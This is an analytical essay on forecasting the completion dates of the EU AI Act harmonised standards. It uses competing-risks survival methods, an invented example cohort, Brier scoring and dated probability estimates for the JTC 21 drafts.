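One way to use this record is to divide the time a project took by the time it was forecast to take, then multiply new forecasts by that ratio. For the forecasts of the whole set made in 2023 and 2024, the ratios had reached 1.8 and 1.6 by October 2026. Both are minimums because the set was still unfinished. In October 2025, the technical boards forecast that the set would take about 14 more months. Multiplying that by 1.8 gives a date around the end of 2027, though the set could easily be finished later.

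### How to count projects that are still open

A forecaster with a register of past projects can treat the unfinished ones the way medical statisticians usually treat patients who are still alive when a study ends, by counting each one for as long as it was observed. Leaving out unfinished projects discards the slow ones and makes committees look faster than they are, while counting them all as failures makes committees look worse than they are.

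Cancelled projects need different treatment from open ones. An open project may still produce a standard, but a cancelled one will not unless somebody revives it. Statisticians call outcomes that rule each other out "competing risks". The standard method for them is the Aalen-Johansen estimate, which gives the cumulative incidence of each outcome, meaning the share of all projects that have reached it by a given time. For publication, the formula is:

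F(t) = sum of S(before tᵢ) × dᵢ / nᵢ, over every month tᵢ up to t in which a project ended

Here, nᵢ is the number of projects still open and under observation just before month tᵢ, and dᵢ and cᵢ are the numbers published and cancelled in that month. S is the estimated share of projects neither published nor cancelled. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − (dᵢ + cᵢ) / nᵢ in each month with a publication or cancellation. Replacing dᵢ with cᵢ in the main formula gives the cumulative incidence of cancellation.

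In an invented cohort of ten projects, five were published, at 24, 30, 36, 36 and 48 months. Two were cancelled, at 18 and 36 months. Three were still open, at 12, 30 and 40 months, when the data were collected.

| Month | Open just before | Published | Cancelled | Total published | Total cancelled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 24 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% | 78% |
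| 30 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 22% | 11% | 67% |
| 36 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

The project last seen at month 12 drops out before the first recorded outcome, so nine remain under observation at month 18. By convention, the project last seen at month 30 counts as one of the seven open just before that month's publication and is removed afterwards. At month 36, 67% of projects are still open, and two of the five under observation are published. That adds 67% × 2/5, or 27 percentage points, to the 22% already published.

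A common mistake is to treat cancelled projects as still in progress. In this cohort, that raises the estimated share published by month 36 from 49% to 55%, and by month 48 from 76% to 100%. The higher figures estimate how many projects would have been published if none had been cancelled, assuming the cancelled ones would have been published at the same rate as the others.

The average time that published projects took is a poor guide to when a standard will be finished. It is just under 35 months, but the estimated share of projects published doesn't pass half until month 48.

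The method relies on open projects being typical of others of the same age. This assumption is reasonable if they are open only because data collection ended before their outcome was known. It fails if a standards body quietly stops updating its entries for troubled projects, or if its public list omits deleted ones, as ISO's catalogue does. Starting from an old list of projects, such as SC 42's 2021 plan, partly avoids this problem. Projects converted to a lesser type of document should count as a third outcome, with their own column.

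### Updating as a project moves

A forecast for a project already under way should take into account that it has survived so far. In the invented cohort, 67% of projects are still open just after month 30, and 53% of the original cohort are published between then and month 48. A project still open just after month 30 therefore has a 53/67, or about 80%, chance of being published by month 48, compared with 76% at the start.

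Having survived so far raises a project's chance of publication only a little here, because only one project in the cohort was cancelled early. In other registers, the chance could fall as a project ages, if the easy projects finish quickly and most of those left are disputed.

A project's stage predicts whether it will be published better than its age does. Suppose that, among projects open at month 30, 75% of those later published had already entered enquiry, compared with 25% of those later cancelled (these percentages are also invented). The starting odds of publication are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Being in enquiry multiplies the odds by 75/25, which gives 12 to 1, or a 92% chance. Not being in enquiry multiplies them by 25/75, which lowers the chance to 57%. The published and cancelled projects must be the same age when compared, or the calculation will count the effect of age twice.

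Forecasts should also be updated after a vote, though the evidence on votes is thin and mixed. EN 18286 recovered from a failed enquiry in less than six months, but the first revision of IEC 62304, the medical software standard, never recovered. A single failed vote with a long list of specific comments probably means a delay of months. A second failure, or an objection to the whole approach, should sharply raise the estimated chance of cancellation.

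Forecasters should also be careful with official dates that have just moved. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the catalogue's expected publication date for EN 18286 moved six months earlier. The new date was nearly certain to be about right, because the final vote had closed by June and almost nothing could still go wrong. A date that moves earlier while a text is still in its first draft is much less reliable.

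### Expert judgement and forecasting platforms

Committee members know things that are not in any register, such as which country is about to object or whether the editor has changed jobs. To get that knowledge without the optimism that comes with it, a forecaster can first show each expert the record of similar projects, then ask privately for a range of dates and the main reasons this project might differ. The forecaster can then take the median of the answers. It is better to hold any group discussion afterwards, because people tend to settle near the first number they hear.

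Questions about the next step work better than questions about the final date. A member of a working group may have little idea when a standard will be published, but can judge quite well whether the group can answer all the comments it has received by the next meeting. It is also useful to ask whether the text will need a second enquiry, which may add most of a year.

Experts' explanations for past delays can also mislead forecasters, because they justify a faster forecast only if the causes have gone away. In its September 2025 slides, JTC 21 attributed its delays to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts who were new to drafting. These explanations are plausible, but the same causes still applied to the remaining drafts a year later.

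Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post a probability on a question, then combine and score the forecasts. This can correct for a committee's optimism, because most forecasters have nothing to gain from an early date. But a specialised question about a standard may attract only a handful of forecasters, all working from the same public catalogue. Confidentiality rules also stop JTC 21's experts, who know most, from explaining their forecasts in public.

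A forecasting question needs to specify which event counts as publication, because sources can date it differently. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval of EN 18286 to June, and its adoption and publication followed in July. European Parliament Research writes that it was published in October, which is when the Official Journal cited it. If a platform had asked whether the standard would be published by the end of September 2026, two careful judges could have given opposite answers. A better question would ask whether the Official Journal will cite a particular standard by a particular date.

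### Scoring past forecasts

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a standard an 80% chance of being finished scores 0.04 if it is finished and 0.64 if it isn't. A forecaster who gives 60% to each of three standards, two of which are finished, averages 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

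About four in five of a forecaster's 80% date ranges should contain the outcome. If only half do, the ranges are too narrow.

A forecast should be scored once its predicted date passes, even if the project is unfinished. If a standard forecast for publication by the end of 2025 is still unpublished on 1 January 2026, the forecast is wrong, though the size of the error is not yet known. An analyst who waits for each standard to be published before calculating the error will score small misses first, large ones years later, and cancelled projects never. This makes forecasts, especially official ones, look more accurate than they were.

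Most official forecasts give a date but no probability, so they cannot be given a Brier score. If CEN and CENELEC added a probability ("80% by March"), both they and outsiders could learn how much weight to give their dates. Including one would also be more honest towards companies that have to plan around those dates.

### Where the remaining AI Act standards stood

At least three of the missing texts have reached enquiry. The dates below come from iTeh's catalogue entries for the drafts on risk management (iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*), cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*) and logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*). The last two columns add two possible times for citation, the Commission's 2026 average of 0.7 years, reported by CEN and CENELEC, and the 94 days that EN 18286 took from adoption.

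| Draft | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Expected publication | Cited after 0.7 years | Cited after 94 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 | 25 September 2027 | 16 April 2027 |
| Risk management | 12 February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | 30 March 2027 | 11 December 2027 | 2 July 2027 |
| Logging | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 | 10 February 2028 | 1 September 2027 |

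The drafts reached enquiry eight to 15 months late. The first high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. If citation takes 0.7 years, CEN and CENELEC must publish a text by about 21 March 2027 for it to be cited by then. The catalogue date for risk management is nine days after that. If the Commission cites the texts as quickly as it cited EN 18286, the cut-off moves to 30 August 2027, and all three texts would meet it with at least three months to spare.

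The Commission's speed therefore matters about as much as the committee's. The Commission may well be faster than average again, since its officials follow the drafting. But the 94 days come from a single standard, which had the Commission's full attention because nothing else was ready. If three or four texts arrive in the same spring, some may have to wait.

It is unclear when the European enquiry on the risk management draft ended. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, but DIN (2026), its German counterpart, took them from 11 September to 11 November. Germany may have waited for a translation, or the enquiry may have run longer than planned. At EN 18286's pace, counting from the start of the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the text in mid-January 2027. If the working group could start on the comments only after the German consultation closed,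 the same pace would put adoption in late April.

The draft also depends on another draft, Part 1 of the framework on logging, transparency and human oversight. This is the only entry in its list of indispensable references, which iTeh Standards reproduces. JTC 21 seems to have split that text into three parts shortly afterwards, judging by the logging draft that entered enquiry in May, which covers only logging. The group will have to correct the reference, and may have to wait for the other parts if it needs them.

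The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but avoids the hardest question, which is what levels are acceptable. This is disappointing for a regulator who wanted a threshold, but it improves the draft's chances by giving countries one less thing to disagree about.

No enquiry date is known for the drafts on datasets, bias and conformity assessment, or for the separate drafts on transparency and human oversight. They face a much tighter schedule. If a draft moved through enquiry and citation at the same pace as EN 18286, it would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027. With the average citation time, the cut-off was 9 July 2026. Under the exceptional measures, a draft that passes its enquiry could skip the final vote. If that cut the time from the start of enquiry to publication to five months, a draft could enter enquiry as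 late as the end of March 2027.

### The forecast

The following estimates, made on 5 December 2026, are judgements based on this record. There are too few comparable projects to calculate them with the cohort method.

| Text | Published by 30 August 2027 | Cited by 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging (each) | 80% | 60% |
| Each text with no known enquiry date | 25% | 15% |
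| The whole requested set | Under 5% | Under 5% |

The 80% estimate is based on each of the three drafts having at least 15 months from the start of its enquiry. EN 18286 needed about eight and a half months, even though it failed its vote. The remaining 20% covers the risk of a second enquiry, a dispute between linked texts or a negative assessment by the Commission. The 60% estimate is based on a 75% chance that a text published by the end of August will be cited in time. Reasonable alternatives to the 60% range from 45% to 75%, depending mostly on whether the Commission is expected to act as quickly as it did before. The evidence is too weak to rank the three drafts.

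If the three were independent, the chance of all being cited in time would be 22%. They share a committee and reviewers, and probably face many of the same objections, so about 35% is more realistic. For the same reason, if one is badly late, a forecaster should lower the estimates for the others.

Each of the three has an 80% chance of being published between January 2027 and spring 2028, with April 2027 as the middle estimate. The last text in the set should follow between late 2027 and the end of 2029, most likely around the middle of 2028. Complete coverage is therefore unlikely by 2 August 2028, when the duties for AI in regulated products begin. To meet that date, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish the last text by about 20 November 2027 if the Commission took its average time to cite it, or by 30 April 2028 if the Commission matched its fastest time.

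These ranges assume that the exceptional measures stay in force, that the request keeps its present scope and that the Commission doesn't replace any of the missing texts with common specifications. Dropping a difficult subject from the request would complete the set sooner, but the standard on that subject would remain unwritten. Postponing the Act again would probably delay the texts, because it would remove the pressure to accept an imperfect draft.

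Small samples justify wide ranges. Even if the final outcomes of all ten projects in a cohort were known, and five had become standards, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 19% to 81%. In the invented cohort, the last step depends on a single project. If that project had been cancelled at month 48 instead of published, the final share of published projects would be 49%, not 76%. The sample of AI Act standards that have gone from enquiry to citation contains only one standard.

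Old records become less relevant when the rules change, and more data from the same period doesn't solve that. A project published at month 48 would typically have reached its final draft around month 42. Under the ISO and IEC rules in force since October 2026, it would need an extension to stay active that long. A forecaster using older ISO projects should check each slow project that was published against the new limit, and count those that would have exceeded it as possible cancellations. Old data on projects' early months is more useful, though committees may now keep projects in the preliminary stage for longer, before the time limit starts to apply.

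In Europe, standards will skip the final vote by default from early 2027, which should speed up undisputed texts but not drafts that fail their enquiry. The gap between easy and hard standards will probably widen, making the average a worse guide to either. Forecasters will learn more from the results of the three enquiries that began in May 2026 than from any average.
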